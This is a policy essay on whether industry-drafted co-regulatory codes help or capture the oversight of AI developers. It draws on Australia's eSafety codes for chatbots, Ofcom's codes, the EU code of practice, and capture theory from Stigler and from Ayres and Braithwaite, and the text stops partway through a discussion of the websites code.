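# Co-regulatory industry codes and frontier AI oversight: cooperation or capture

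## What co-regulation is and why it matters for frontier AI

On 9 September 2025 Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, approved six sets of binding rules for online services, three of which cover AI chatbots, including "companion" bots that simulate a friend or partner. Industry associations wrote all six. One of them, the Digital Industry Group Inc (DIGI), represents Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok among others, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Overview of the Phase 2 Industry Codes* (2025). Under the rules, a service that adds a chatbot must assess how likely children are to get sexual, violent or self-harm material from it, and must check users' ages if the risk is high. A company that breaches a direction to comply may have to pay up to A$49.5 million, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that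 encourage suicide*.

In co-regulation, industry writes or helps write the rules, and a public regulator approves and enforces them. In self-regulation, industry writes and enforces its own rules without a regulator's approval. In direct regulation, the legislature or the regulator writes the rules and a public body enforces them.

Governments now have to choose among these regulatory models for frontier AI oversight. Such oversight is public supervision of the developers of the most capable AI models, aimed at severe risks such as large-scale cyberattacks or help with weapons. The European Union published a code for these developers in July 2025, after they took part in drafting it. In contrast, Australia is replacing its industry codes for online safety with a general duty of care, which its parliament passed in November 2026 and which will take over from the codes a year later (Daily Maverick,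 *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content*, 2026).

### Who drafts, who approves, who enforces

Documents with labels such as "code of practice" range from company promises to something close to statute, so it is more useful to classify them by who drafts, approves and enforces them than by label.

| Arrangement | Who drafts | Who approves | Who enforces | Type |
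|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's industry codes | Industry associations, at eSafety's request | eSafety | eSafety | Co-regulation |
| Ofcom's codes (UK) | Ofcom, the communications regulator, after consultation | Parliament, where either House can reject a draft | Ofcom, through the duties behind the codes | Direct regulation |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | Independent chairs, with input from model providers and others | The AI Office and AI Board assess it; the European Commission may approve it | The AI Office, through the AI Act; the code is voluntary | A looser form of co-regulation |
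| Voluntary company commitments | The company | The company | The company | Self-regulation |

The Australian model gives industry the most control over the text of any scheme in the table that has a public enforcer. Under the Online Safety Act 2021 (Australian Parliament, 2021), the eSafety Commissioner asks an association representing a section of the online industry to produce a code and allows it at least 120 days. The association has to publish a draft, take comments from the public and companies for at least 30 days, and consult the Commissioner. She may then register the code, which makes it enforceable, if she is satisfied that it provides "appropriate community safeguards". If the draft falls short, she may write the rules herself as an industry standard. She may also do this once a code has been registered for 180 days, if she finds it deficient and the association fails to fix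 it.

Two features of this design favour codes, which industry writes, over standards, which the regulator writes. First, a company that breaches a standard is immediately liable to a civil penalty under the Act, whereas a company that breaches a code first receives a warning or a direction to comply, and is liable to a penalty only if it defies the direction. Second, Parliament can disallow a standard but not a code, a difference the eSafety Commissioner acknowledged in the *eSafety statement regarding industry codes and standards*.

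British law reverses the order by having the regulator, Ofcom, draft the codes. Under the UK Parliament's *Providers of regulated user-to-user services and regulated search services*, the part of the Online Safety Act 2023 that covers these codes, Ofcom must consult representatives of the companies, users, children and people who have suffered harm. The Secretary of State, the responsible minister, can order changes on limited grounds such as national security and then lays the draft before Parliament, where either House has 40 days to reject it. A company that adopts the measures Ofcom's codes recommend counts as complying with the matching legal duty, and a company that prefers another method may try to satisfy Ofcom that it works as well.

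The EU code borrows from both. The AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI, appointed independent experts to chair the drafting and opened the process to nearly 1,000 participants. The companies that make the models also had dedicated workshops with the chairs, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Most participants lacked this access, but the companies did not have the final say over the text. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, called the code a non-binding guide to how providers can meet their duties under the AI Act. These binding duties took effect in August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them one year later for new models and two years later for existing ones, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

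Voluntary commitments are at the far end. An AI developer that publishes a policy on when it will test a model, and what it will do if the tests go badly, answers all three questions itself and can rewrite the policy when it likes.

### Codes, staff and contact

Regulators and industry also grow close in ways other than drafting codes. Staff move between them in both directions, which is known as the revolving door. In online safety, many of the people who move come from trust and safety, the company teams that write and enforce rules on harmful content and conduct. Their counterparts in AI work on model testing and safeguards. Officials and companies also meet at workshops, at consultations and in private.

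These relationships can occur separately. A regulator that writes all its own rules, as Ofcom does, can still recruit heavily from the companies it supervises, so a finding about one relationship does not apply to the others. The evidence for each also differs. Anyone can compare successive drafts of a code line by line, and staff movement can be studied statistically through career histories. Meetings appear in diaries and registers, if the agency publishes them, but these seldom show what anyone said.

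### Why the overseer needs the companies

A frontier AI regulator has to find out what a model can do, judge whether the developer has assessed the dangers honestly and competently, check that the safeguards work, and order changes when they do not. Under the EU's scheme, providers of models that may carry systemic risks must assess and mitigate those risks themselves before the AI Office examines what they have done, so the providers initially hold most of the evidence.

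Online safety regulators have the same problem in a milder form. Australia's eSafety Commissioner served legal notices on four companion-chatbot companies to learn how they were protecting children (*eSafety requires providers of AI companion chatbots to explain*). But it could also gather information itself. It surveyed children about their use of social media, and the new Australian law will let its staff use fake accounts to investigate platforms. Neither method transfers well to frontier AI. A survey cannot detect a capability that the public has not yet used, and a fake account reaches only products already on sale. To examine a model before release, or one that a developer runs only inside the company, a regulator needs access that the developer grants or the law compels. Even when the law compels access, officials have to know what to ask for.

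Much of the experience of building and testing the most capable models is inside the companies that make them, so an agency that refuses to hire from industry has fewer experts to choose from. But the AI Office found independent experts to chair its working groups, which suggests that universities and research institutes can supply some of the knowledge. It is less clear whether they can supply enough people for continuous supervision.

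### Two claims about cooperation

Supporters of close relationships argue that cooperation makes oversight faster, better informed and easier to comply with. Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, defended the Australian codes on roughly these grounds, arguing that because industry drafted them, the public could be confident that they reflected "what the technology industry itself considers to be proportionate and feasible". A company that helped write a rule will struggle to argue later that the rule is unworkable. Industry drafting can also supply practical detail that a broad statute lacks. When Parliament replaced the codes, DIGI complained that the new law was too vague for businesses to know how to comply, as Daily Maverick reported. DIGI has an obvious interest in saying so, but any general duty is open to this complaint until a regulator or a court fills in the detail.

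The evidence on whether industry drafts codes faster than regulators is mixed. Australia's eSafety requested its second round of industry codes in July 2024, and registered three after about a year and the other six after fourteen months. Both took less time than the 18 months the UK Parliament gave Ofcom to submit its first drafts after the Online Safety Act passed, with up to 12 more if needed. But Australia's first round, which eSafety began in September 2021, produced no code in force before December 2023. The EU process, with its hundreds of participants, missed its statutory deadline of 2 May 2025.

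Critics answer that cooperation produces weak rules and reluctant enforcement. They read Inman Grant's sentence as a warning that a code reflecting what industry considers feasible lets companies limit what the public can ask of them. eSafety itself described the codes as enshrining good practice that many major services already followed. Such codes require little change from the leading companies, although they can still do good by forcing laggards to catch up. That benefit is less certain in frontier AI, because the leading developers make up much of the regulated group and safety practice is too new for anyone to be sure it is good enough to copy. The companies with the most influence over a draft may also shape it to suit themselves at the expense of smaller ones. Mark Nottingham, a specialist in internet standards, raised that objection to Australia's first draft codes in 2022, when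 he argued that they heavily favoured the big platforms over small businesses, community groups and individuals.

A regulator that depends on companies for information, and expects to negotiate the next code with them, has reasons to avoid a public fight over enforcement. It may also have its own reputation to protect. Months before the codes' obligations took effect, Inman Grant called their registration a best-practice example of regulator and industry working together, so she has something to lose by announcing that the codes do not work. These are reasons to expect reluctance to enforce the codes, but only the enforcement record can show whether the regulator was reluctant.

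The two claims are compatible, because an official can learn how a safeguard works and, in the same meeting, be persuaded to ask for less of it. The disagreement is about which effect tends to be larger, and whether institutions can keep the learning while limiting the persuasion.

### What would count as capture

Regulatory capture occurs when laws or their application are steered away from the public interest and toward that of the regulated industry. It can happen without corruption, as in cultural capture, where officials who spend years among industry people may come to share their outlook.

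A charge of capture needs evidence that the rules, or the way the regulator applies them, are weaker than the public interest requires, and that industry influence caused the weakness.

The first part needs a standard from outside the relationship. The legal test of "appropriate community safeguards" is not enough on its own, because eSafety applies it, and a captured regulator would find that the test had been met. Better standards include what the regulator asked for before negotiations began, what other countries require of the same companies, the judgement of experts with no stake, and what happens to the people the rule should protect. Several of these exist for the Australian codes. eSafety published a position paper in July 2024, before the associations started drafting, and Britain has required "highly effective" age checks on platforms that allow pornography since July 2025. Each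 standard has flaws. A position paper may already be modest if eSafety expected resistance, and a foreign rule may itself be too strict or too weak.

The second part is harder, since weak rules and weak enforcement have many causes. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) attributed eSafety's difficulty in policing the technology companies to a lack of resources and enforcement powers. If that is right, it explains poor enforcement even if the regulator never deferred to industry. The statute may also be a cause. The Act required eSafety to ask industry for a draft first and allowed a standard only if that failed, so a Commissioner who accepted an adequate code when she would have written a stronger one was following Parliament's design. The question is then why Parliament chose that design or kept the regulator short of money. If industry lobbying explains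 the choice, it is capture through law, and the fault lies with the legislature rather than the regulator's staff.

Frequent contact between a regulator and industry does not by itself prove capture. Australian law requires the associations to consult the Commissioner, and British law requires Ofcom to consult the companies' representatives, so neither scheme allows the regulator to keep its distance. A rule may also change after a meeting for a good reason, such as a company showing that a measure would not work. The useful questions are whether the change left the public less protected and whether officials had any reason for it beyond the industry's preference.

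A regulator's refusal of a draft code does not prove that it avoided deferring to industry. In the first round, the eSafety Commissioner initially accepted only five of the eight codes she had requested, as the Australian Government announced at the time, and she later wrote industry standards herself for part of the industry. In the second, she told the associations in April 2025 that their drafts did too little about chatbots, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *eSafety receives final draft industry codes to protect children from porn*. Both decisions are evidence that she did not simply defer to industry. But an association that expects a refusal can start with a weak draft, and a regulator can win real improvements to it and still settle for less than it would have written on its own. Comparing the final text with the first draft therefore overstates the regulator's success, and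 comparing it with the regulator's original demands is more informative.

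## What theory predicts: cooperation and capture grow from the same conditions

A regulator may settle for less than it first asked for because the industry is better organised than the public, because officials know only what companies tell them, or because officials have come to see the matter as the companies do. Other theorists treat the same closeness between regulator and industry as the best way to get companies to comply.

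### Industry demand for regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in his 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation* that regulation as a rule is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The idea of "regulatory capture" has been associated with him since, although he never used the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

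Stigler started from the state's power to coerce, which no company has. An industry can ask the state for money, barriers against new competitors, measures that weaken substitute products, or price controls. He expected industries to prefer barriers to money, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. For example, American limits on oil imports cost consumers about $5 billion a year. He estimated that $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the industry equally well, but refiners would have had to share it with every new refinery.

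Voters allow this because they cannot vote on every regulation, and each loses too little to make studying the subject worthwhile. A small group of producers with a lot at stake also organises more easily than scattered consumers. Stigler took this point from the economist Mancur Olson, according to the online publication ProMarket (2021).

His main test concerned the weight limits that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s. He expected states to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where railways carried freight over long distances and so competed less with trucks, and where the roads were good. For four-wheel trucks, all three factors mattered and together explained about half of the variation between states. For six-wheel trucks, they explained about a quarter, and the effect of road quality was too weak to be statistically reliable. The test supports his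 theory only in part, because road quality stands for the public's interest in undamaged highways, and the results are consistent with legislatures answering to both organised interests and the public. An otherwise admiring essay in ProMarket put overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

Capture can also produce stricter rules. Texas and Louisiana helped the railways by limiting trucks that competed with them. Trucks serving two or more railway stations could carry only 7,000 pounds, while those serving just one could carry 14,000. In their *Introduction* to a collection on preventing capture, Carpenter and Moss (2014) describe critics' complaint that companies can use a captured regulator to block rivals. A rule that protects the public can also have this effect. The economist Sam Peltzman gives two examples, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*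 (2022): proving that a new drug is safe and effective costs small innovators proportionally more than established firms, and the American banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to close.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies this argument to AI through the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists", in which a group with a moral case for a rule and a group that profits from it support the same law. It argues that AI safety advocates supply the moral case and large developers gain from costs that smaller rivals cannot afford. The institute would prefer private bodies to govern AI, and it gives no example of an AI law that has had this effect. Industry influence does not always favour the largest companies. Stigler found that the smallest oil refineries received import quotas worth 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%, because small firms have more influence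 in politics than in the market.

### Dependence on information and a shared outlook

A company may also influence a regulator by knowing more. Financial firms know more than their clients or regulators, so officials have to deal with them constantly to do their job, according to *Corrupt or Collaborative*, a study by CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers. The study adds that these contacts are difficult to classify objectively as essential or corrupting. A company can tell the regulator that a safeguard would cost too much or would not work, and an agency that cannot run its own test has little basis for disagreeing. The company may believe what it says. Rules against bribery and conflicts of interest would not solve this problem, but independent expertise might.

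Cultural capture affects officials' judgement rather than their information. According to ProMarket, the scholar James Kwak identified three mechanisms behind it. Regulators are more likely to accept positions from people they see as members of their own group, people they regard as having higher status, and people in their social networks. An AI official who trained alongside a developer's researchers and admires their work could be subject to all three.

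Kwak (2013), in the *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, found it hard to separate cultural capture from ordinary ideology, since an official may favour light regulation out of conviction. In a later essay, *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he conceded that regulatory decisions always have several sufficient causes and that data on officials' social ties are scarce. It would help to compare officials who have close ties to industry with equally informed people who don't. If the officials are more lenient, cultural capture becomes more plausible, although they may have been lenient before they sought out industry contacts.

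### How much proof a charge of capture needs

In *Corralling Capture* (2013), the legal scholar David Engstrom called capture a "much-abused" idea and asked for more rigour in its use. Carpenter and Moss require an accuser to show not only that companies got their way but that regulators abandoned the public interest at the industry's behest, according to *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of their collection in The New Rambler.

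Carpenter and Moss admitted that probably no case meets this test without controversy. The closest case they could name was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator, in the early 1970s. Stigler had pointed out that the board had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938. But Carpenter and Moss thought the evidence was weaker than most people assume, even in this case.

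This test protects agencies from careless accusations, but a regulator could come to strongly favor an industry before anyone could prove it. Where the harms are severe, waiting for proof may do more harm than acting on a false alarm. Evidence too weak to support a finding of capture can therefore still justify precautions, such as publishing records of officials' meetings.

### The case for cooperation

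In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite made the best-known case for cooperative regulation. They argued that a regulator should begin by trusting a company, punish it if it cheats, and forgive it when it reforms, a strategy game theorists call tit-for-tat.

One reason to start gently is that inspectors learn more that way. Braithwaite saw many coal-mine safety directors and nursing directors take inspectors aside to point out hazards that head office would not pay to fix. An inspector who arrives as a tough law enforcer gets few such tips. But informants also talk because they fear punishment and expect to avoid it by helping, so an agency that never punishes loses these tips too.

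The threat of punishment has to be credible. An agency whose only power is to close a company down will rarely dare use it, and the company knows this. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore proposed a pyramid of sanctions. Most cases stay at the base, where inspectors persuade. If persuasion fails, the agency can send a warning letter, then impose a civil fine, then prosecute, then suspend the company's licence or shut a plant, and finally revoke the licence. The company also gains less by stalling, because each delay brings a harsher sanction.

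They proposed a second pyramid for whole industries, which rises from self-regulation to enforced self-regulation, then to government rules with discretionary punishment, and finally to government rules with automatic punishment. Australia's Online Safety Act contains simple versions of both pyramids, with warnings before fines and industry standards as the fallback for inadequate codes.

Ayres and Braithwaite claimed that the higher an agency can escalate, the less often it will need to. In a study of 96 Australian regulators, Braithwaite and a colleague had found a group that almost never used its enormous powers. The Reserve Bank, for example, could take over banks. But the study could not measure whether these agencies achieved their goals, so it cannot show whether the threat made companies obey or the agencies were too deferential to carry it out.

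Enforced self-regulation gives each company more responsibility than an industry code does. The company writes rules for its own operations, and the regulator approves them or sends them back. An internal compliance group then checks that the company follows them, while government inspectors audit the group. If managers overrule the group, its director commits a crime by failing to report this to the regulator. Breaking the approved rules is also an offence. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a safety team with a legal duty to tell the regulator when executives reject its advice.

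Supporters expect such rules to fit each company better, change faster and win more commitment from staff. Insiders can also inspect more thoroughly. At one Australian drug plant, the American parent company sent three inspectors for more than a week twice a year, while the government sent one inspector for one day a year. This shows that companies can regulate themselves closely, but Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledged that they are not necessarily willing to.

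A company's own rules can carry legal force. In the United States, a court sentenced a Vanhoose Coal Company official to 60 days in prison for failing to follow a government-approved roof-support plan, after a roof fall killed one miner and injured another. Internal reports raise a difficulty, because inspectors may be less frank if regulators read their findings. Companies made this argument about quality inspectors in drug-testing laboratories, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agreed not to request the findings routinely. Ayres and Braithwaite would keep such reports private only while management follows the advice in them.

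They also saw a risk of capture, because campaigners who would fight a weak national rule may not notice a weak rule for one factory. They therefore wanted some limits, such as the maximum dust level in coal mines, to be national and non-negotiable.

### Why cooperation and capture share conditions

Ayres and Braithwaite observed that the conditions that help a regulator and a company cooperate also help them collude. This observation is part of their most important argument about capture, which they published in 1991 and made a chapter of the book.

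In the study of 96 agencies, regulators were less likely to prosecute when they supervised few companies, covered a single industry, had the same inspectors repeatedly meet the same companies, and drew more of their inspectors from the industry. A capture theorist would see this as deference, while a game theorist would see it as trust, because people who expect to meet again have a reason to keep their promises. Both explanations fit the findings, so a low prosecution rate cannot by itself show which is correct.

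Repeated contact helps corruption in the same way. It lets each side gradually test the other's reliability and makes a corrupt deal more valuable because the favours recur. Ayres and Braithwaite compared this to policing, where corruption is more common in squads that deal regularly with illegal gambling or drug trafficking than in those that investigate murders.

The usual remedies for capture therefore also weaken cooperation. Rotating inspectors makes collusion harder but removes the reason to build trust. Detailed rules leave less room for both favours and sensible solutions. An agency that covers several industries is less close to each of them but also understands each one less well.

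Ayres and Braithwaite also argued that some capture is beneficial. In an example they took from the political scientist John Scholz, a company removes 100 tons of sulphur at a cost of $2 million if it cuts pollution in good faith and the agency enforces flexibly. If the company does only what the letter of the rule requires and the agency enforces it strictly, the company removes 75 tons at a cost of $3 million. An agency that cares somewhat about the company's costs may be less tempted to demand a pointless extra device from a company that is already cooperating, which can help both sides reach the better outcome. But an agency with too much sympathy may also tolerate cheating.

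### An illustrative game

A simple game shows why a remedy for collusion can destroy honest cooperation before it stops the collusion. In each round, the company can cooperate by complying in good faith or defect by evading the rules, and the regulator can cooperate by enforcing flexibly or defect by enforcing strictly. The payoffs are illustrative, and each cell gives the company's payoff first.

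| | Regulator cooperates | Regulator defects |
|---|---|---|
| Company cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Company defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the two sides meet only once, each does better by defecting whatever the other does, and both end up with a payoff of 1. If they meet repeatedly, their choices also depend on how much they value future rounds. The discount factor, δ, is the weight each side gives to the next round compared with the present one. It is lower when the sides are impatient or less likely to meet again.

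Suppose both follow a strategy called grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other side defects and then defecting forever. Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Defecting now earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation pays if:

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which gives δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

Now suppose the two can make a side bargain. The regulator overlooks breaches, and the company offers an easy working relationship or the prospect of a job. Each gets 4 per round, and the public pays through weaker protection. If breaking the bargain also earns 5 once and 1 thereafter, the bargain survives when:

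δ ≥ (5 − 4)/(5 − 1) = 0.25

The bargain needs less patience than honest cooperation because it gives both sides a higher payoff. If the agency rotates its staff and δ falls from, say, 0.6 to 0.45, the two sides can still sustain the bargain but not honest cooperation. At 0.45, defecting is worth about 5.8, honest cooperation about 5.5 and the bargain about 7.3.

This result depends on the size of the bargain. At a discount factor of 0.45, any bargain worth less than 3.2 to each side would also collapse. The result also assumes that a new official takes over the old one's bargain. If collusion depends on personal trust, rotation will damage it more than calculated here.

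The risk of exposure by a third party works differently because it lowers the value of the bargain without shortening the relationship. Suppose a journalist or campaign group has a one in ten chance of exposing the bargain in any round, and exposure would reduce each side's payoff by more than 10. The bargain is then worth less than 3, so both sides prefer honest cooperation as long as δ is at least 0.5. If the agency has already rotated its staff and δ is 0.45, the risk of exposure ends the bargain but leaves the two sides in mutual hostility. In this game, an agency would do better to keep experienced staff in place and open their dealings to scrutiny.

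The same payoffs can illustrate how sympathy changes an agency's behaviour. Ayres and Braithwaite modelled capture as the weight an agency gives to the company's payoff alongside its own. If that weight is more than 20%, the agency would rather tolerate evasion than retaliate, because it values the company's gain of 5. It would stop wanting to punish a cooperating company only if the weight were above 40%. With these payoffs, the harmful effect of sympathy appears at a lower weight than the useful one. Other payoffs can reverse the order, so the model does not show that sympathy is always harmful.

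### Tripartism

Ayres and Braithwaite's answer to capture was tripartism, which makes a public-interest group a third party in regulation. The group would see all the information the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with the company, and have the same right as the regulator to take the company to court. In workplace safety, this group could be a trade union.

A company that wants leniency would then have to win over the group as well as the agency. If several groups had these rights, it would have to win over all of them, and any group that refused could take the case to court. The company could still capture a group's leaders. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore wanted rival groups and rival candidates within each group to be able to replace leaders who had been captured.

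A third party can also be too hostile. A group may prefer a public fight to a settlement that would protect people better, because fights attract members and donations. Scholz found across 34 American states that labour involvement made workplace safety enforcement less effective. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted this result because he measured involvement by the number of complaints workers filed, and poor enforcement may have caused the complaints. They argued that groups become zealous mainly when regulators exclude them, since a group without information cannot tell an honest company from a cheat. In the illustrative game, if a group attacks honest cooperation by mistake and cuts the value of cooperating from 3 to 2.5, the patience needed to sustain cooperation rises from 0.5 to 0.625.

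*Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimated the many subtle ways in which interest groups exert influence, and that their proposals would probably not make regulation better serve the general welfare. Ayres and Braithwaite themselves called their case purely theoretical, asked for experiments, and suggested that a realistic aim was for public-interest groups to become credible watchdogs rather than equal partners. They designed the simple version of tripartism for enforcing settled rules and thought it gave the public too narrow a role in writing new ones, so it offers limited guidance on who should take part in drafting an industry code.

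### How well frontier AI fits these models

R Street cites research that found five or six companies taking turns in the lead in frontier AI, with about ten close behind. A group this small can organise its lobbying easily, as Stigler would expect, and repeated meetings between its staff and the same officials help both honest cooperation and collusion. Small numbers may also weaken the top of the sanctions pyramid. A government that relies on a developer's models, or wants its country to lead in AI, may hesitate to shut that developer down, and the lower sanctions lose their effect if nobody believes the threat of a shutdown.

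Rapid change favours enforced self-regulation in one respect, because company-specific rules can adapt faster than a general statute. But a company racing its competitors may care more about its next release than about its reputation with the regulator years later. In the illustrative game, a fall in the company's discount factor to 0.4 would end honest cooperation but not the side bargain. Staff rotation has the same effect.

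The shortage of independent expertise affects tripartism most. Ayres and Braithwaite warned that tripartism will not work if the weaker party has no power or information of its own. A campaign group may take part in oversight and still be unable to tell whether a developer tested a model properly. Governments could pay for technical advisers, as Ayres and Braithwaite suggested for other fields, but the advisers would need access to the models and independence from the companies.

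The hardest assumption to satisfy is that each side soon learns what the other has done. If harms are rare, a developer could skimp on safety for years before anything went wrong. Suppose the regulator discovers cheating only after five rounds, and the company earns 5 in each of them. Honest cooperation then requires δ⁵ ≥ 0.5, so the discount factor δ must be at least about 0.87 instead of 0.5. Delay is less of a problem for a side bargain, because a company knows immediately whether the regulator has let it off. Frequent inspections and protected whistleblowers would help the regulator discover cheating sooner.

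The risk of severe harm also weakens the case for tit-for-tat, which tolerates a first breach and responds afterwards. That is reasonable for a late safety report, but not for a breach that could kill many people. For such risks, Ayres and Braithwaite's argument for non-negotiable limits applies more strongly than their argument for persuasion. A regulator could still negotiate how a developer tests its models while requiring tests before release.

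### What evidence would support each theory

Several of these theories predict the same behaviour. An agency may impose few fines because companies fear its powers or because it defers to them. The agency's response when a company keeps breaking the rules after a warning is more informative than the number of fines.

| Theory | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Industry demand for regulation | Final rules drop the regulator's original demands where they would cost companies most, without a good technical reason | Costly demands survive strong industry opposition |
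| Stricter rules that burden rivals | Large companies support expensive rules that add little safety and drive out smaller firms | Large companies oppose the rules, or smaller firms get lighter duties |
| Dependence on information | Officials accept technical claims they cannot check, and reject more of them once they have their own experts | Officials with few experts of their own regularly find and correct companies' errors |
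| Cultural capture | Officials with industry ties are more lenient than equally informed colleagues, with no personal gain | Officials from industry are equally strict or stricter |
| Cooperative regulation | Companies disclose more and fix problems sooner, and the agency escalates against those that do not | Repeated breaches bring only more persuasion |
| Shared conditions for cooperation and capture | Long relationships bring both better information and more leniency, and outside scrutiny reduces the leniency | Close relationships improve compliance without leniency, even where nobody outside is watching |

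## How Australia's industry codes were drafted and what the regulator changed

If industry steers its own regulation, as Stigler expected, the regulator's most expensive demands should disappear before the rules take effect. Australia's codes are a partial test of this prediction, because the eSafety Commissioner's objections to both rounds of drafts are public.

### The procedure

The Online Safety Act sets out a sequence of industry draft, public comment and registration, but leaves some steps to practice. The Commissioner sends industry associations a notice that lists what a code must cover and sets a deadline. The associations then submit their final text with a request for registration, in which they explain their choices. In both rounds, the Commissioner first told the associations that their drafts fell short and let them try again. Codes generally took effect six months after she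 registered them. If she makes a standard instead, she must first consult the public.

Parliament had less control over the codes that industry wrote than over the standards that a public official wrote, because it could disallow only the standards. In August 2025 the Senate referred the search engine code, which the Commissioner had registered in June, to a committee for inquiry, according to the eSafety Commissioner. The committee could criticise the code but could not strike it out.

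### The illegal-content codes, 2021 to 2024

The first round covered the worst material, such as child sexual abuse and terrorist content. eSafety began the work in September 2021 and in April 2022 sent notices covering eight sections of the industry. Six associations published eight drafts and took comments until 2 October, according to iTnews' *Online industry safety code drafts go public*. DIGI, which led the drafting with the telecoms association Communications Alliance, says more than 285 industry participants worked on the codes over 21 months.

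The associations submitted the codes in November 2022, and Inman Grant sent them back the following February. Some of her objections were about legal scope. InnovationAus' *Industry releases draft online safety codes, reveals eSafety concerns* reported that seven of the eight drafts covered "Australian end-users", which she took to mean people who ordinarily live in Australia, but she wanted the codes to cover anyone physically in the country.

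The associations resubmitted all eight codes on 31 March 2023. Two months later the Commissioner accepted five, refused two and asked the search engine companies to rewrite theirs to deal with AI, according to iTnews' *eSafety rejects two sectors' commitments to reduce illegal and harmful content*. She registered the rewritten search engine code that September.

One refused draft (the "websites code") covered "designated internet services", a broad category that includes websites, apps, online file storage and most stand-alone AI services. The other (the "messaging code") covered "relevant electronic services", which include email, messaging, dating and multiplayer games. eSafety (2023) concluded that the websites code lacked appropriate safeguards on matters of substantial relevance to the community.

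eSafety then wrote standards for both categories. The drafts that eSafety (2023) put out for comment that November also covered abuse and pro-terror material that people create with open-source software and generative AI. Both standards took effect on 22 December 2024, according to eSafety's *Register of industry codes and industry standards for online safety*. The first round therefore ended with six codes and two standards.

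These standards are the closest Australian comparison between industry and regulator drafting, because both sides wrote rules for the same services. eSafety's *Registration of the Designated Internet Services Standard* (2024) describes the websites standard as filling gaps in the industry draft and strengthening its safeguards, though eSafety is not a neutral judge of its own text. But Everingham's *eSafety Commissioner to register three adult content codes* reports that one of the standards requires companies to scan cloud storage for child sexual abuse material and remove it. A duty that demanding suggests the regulator changed more than the industry's wording.

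The refusals also delayed protection. The first five codes took effect in December 2023, a year before the standards.

### The age-restricted codes, 2024 to 2025

The second round covered material unsuitable for children, such as pornography, extreme violence and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. eSafety's *Background to the Age-Restricted Codes* gives most of the chronology.

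| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2024 | eSafety sent notices to five associations and published a position paper suggesting measures |
| 22 October to 22 November 2024 | The associations took public comments on their drafts |
| 13 December 2024 | eSafety extended the deadline, which had been 19 December |
| 28 February 2025 | The associations submitted seven codes |
| 27 March 2025 | They submitted the eighth, for app stores |
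| 20 April 2025 | The Commissioner told them that, in her preliminary view, the codes fell short |
| 20 May 2025 | The associations submitted revised drafts |
| 27 June 2025 | The Commissioner registered the codes for search engines, hosting services and internet service providers |
| 4 July 2025 | The associations submitted final drafts of the others, after she had asked for further changes in June |
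| 9 September 2025 | The Commissioner registered the remaining six |

The associations invited more than 250 stakeholders to comment. They asked for more time because the government had just introduced a law to keep children under 16 off social media.

The Commissioner's complaints in April were similar to those eSafety had been raising about successive drafts since October 2024, according to the eSafety Commissioner. These repeated complaints fit the tactic of starting with a weak draft, but the associations may also have genuinely disagreed with her about what companies could do.

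Official statements differ on how many codes there were. The Online Safety Act divides the online industry into eight sections, and eSafety counted eight codes when it received the revised drafts in May 2025. By late June it counted nine, because social media had two codes, one for core features such as posting and one for messaging. Everingham reported in June that five codes were still waiting, which matches the older count, since three of eight had passed.

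The ninth code repeated the messaging code's requirements for social networks with chat functions, so that each network could follow rules written for social media. It did not cover any new kind of company. The first round had only one social media code, and a network that also counted as a messaging service had to follow eSafety's messaging standard, which prevails over that code according to eSafety Commissioner guidance.

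### Who wrote them

DIGI was one of five associations that drafted the age-restricted codes. The other four represented telecoms companies such as Telstra and Optus, mobile companies such as Motorola, electronics suppliers such as Samsung, and games companies such as Nintendo and Roblox. A sixth association, BSA | the Software Alliance, helped draft the first round of codes, according to eSafety's *Social Media Services Online Safety Code* (2023), but eSafety did not send it a notice in the second.

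The drafters varied from code to code. eSafety's *Variation Notice* (2024) for the websites code, which covers most stand-alone AI services, is addressed to DIGI and the associations for mobile, telecoms and consumer electronics companies. Companies that build AI models, such as Google and Meta, were represented through DIGI when industry wrote the rules for chatbots. The notices and codes name associations rather than companies, so they do not show which company proposed or resisted each clause.

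### What changed in the text

In May 2025 eSafety published the Commissioner's main objections to the February and March drafts. Comparing them with the registered codes gives a reasonable picture of what changed, although she had an interest in stressing how much she had improved the drafts.

| Objection | Registered websites code | Registered messaging code |
|---|---|---|
| Key codes had no age assurance, meaning methods of checking or estimating a user's age | High-risk AI services must check ages (measure 10.1) | Services for sharing pornography or self-harm material must check ages (7.1), as must high-risk chatbot features (16.1) |
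| Drafts did too little about sexualised AI chatbots | Companies must assess the risk from AI services separately for five kinds of material (clause 4.2(b)) | Companies must assess companion chatbots separately from the rest of the service (clause 4.2(b)) |
| Parents had to switch on protections that should be on by default | Moderate-risk AI services must either check ages or block the material for everyone (10.2) | Moderate-risk chatbot features have the same choice (16.2) |

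#### The websites code

The main rules for stand-alone chatbots are in eSafety's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025), the registered version of the industry's text. They apply to AI services that can generate pornography, other highly sexual material, self-harm material, high-impact violence or instructions for violence. The company providing the service rates the risk that Australian children will generate each kind of material as high, moderate or low.

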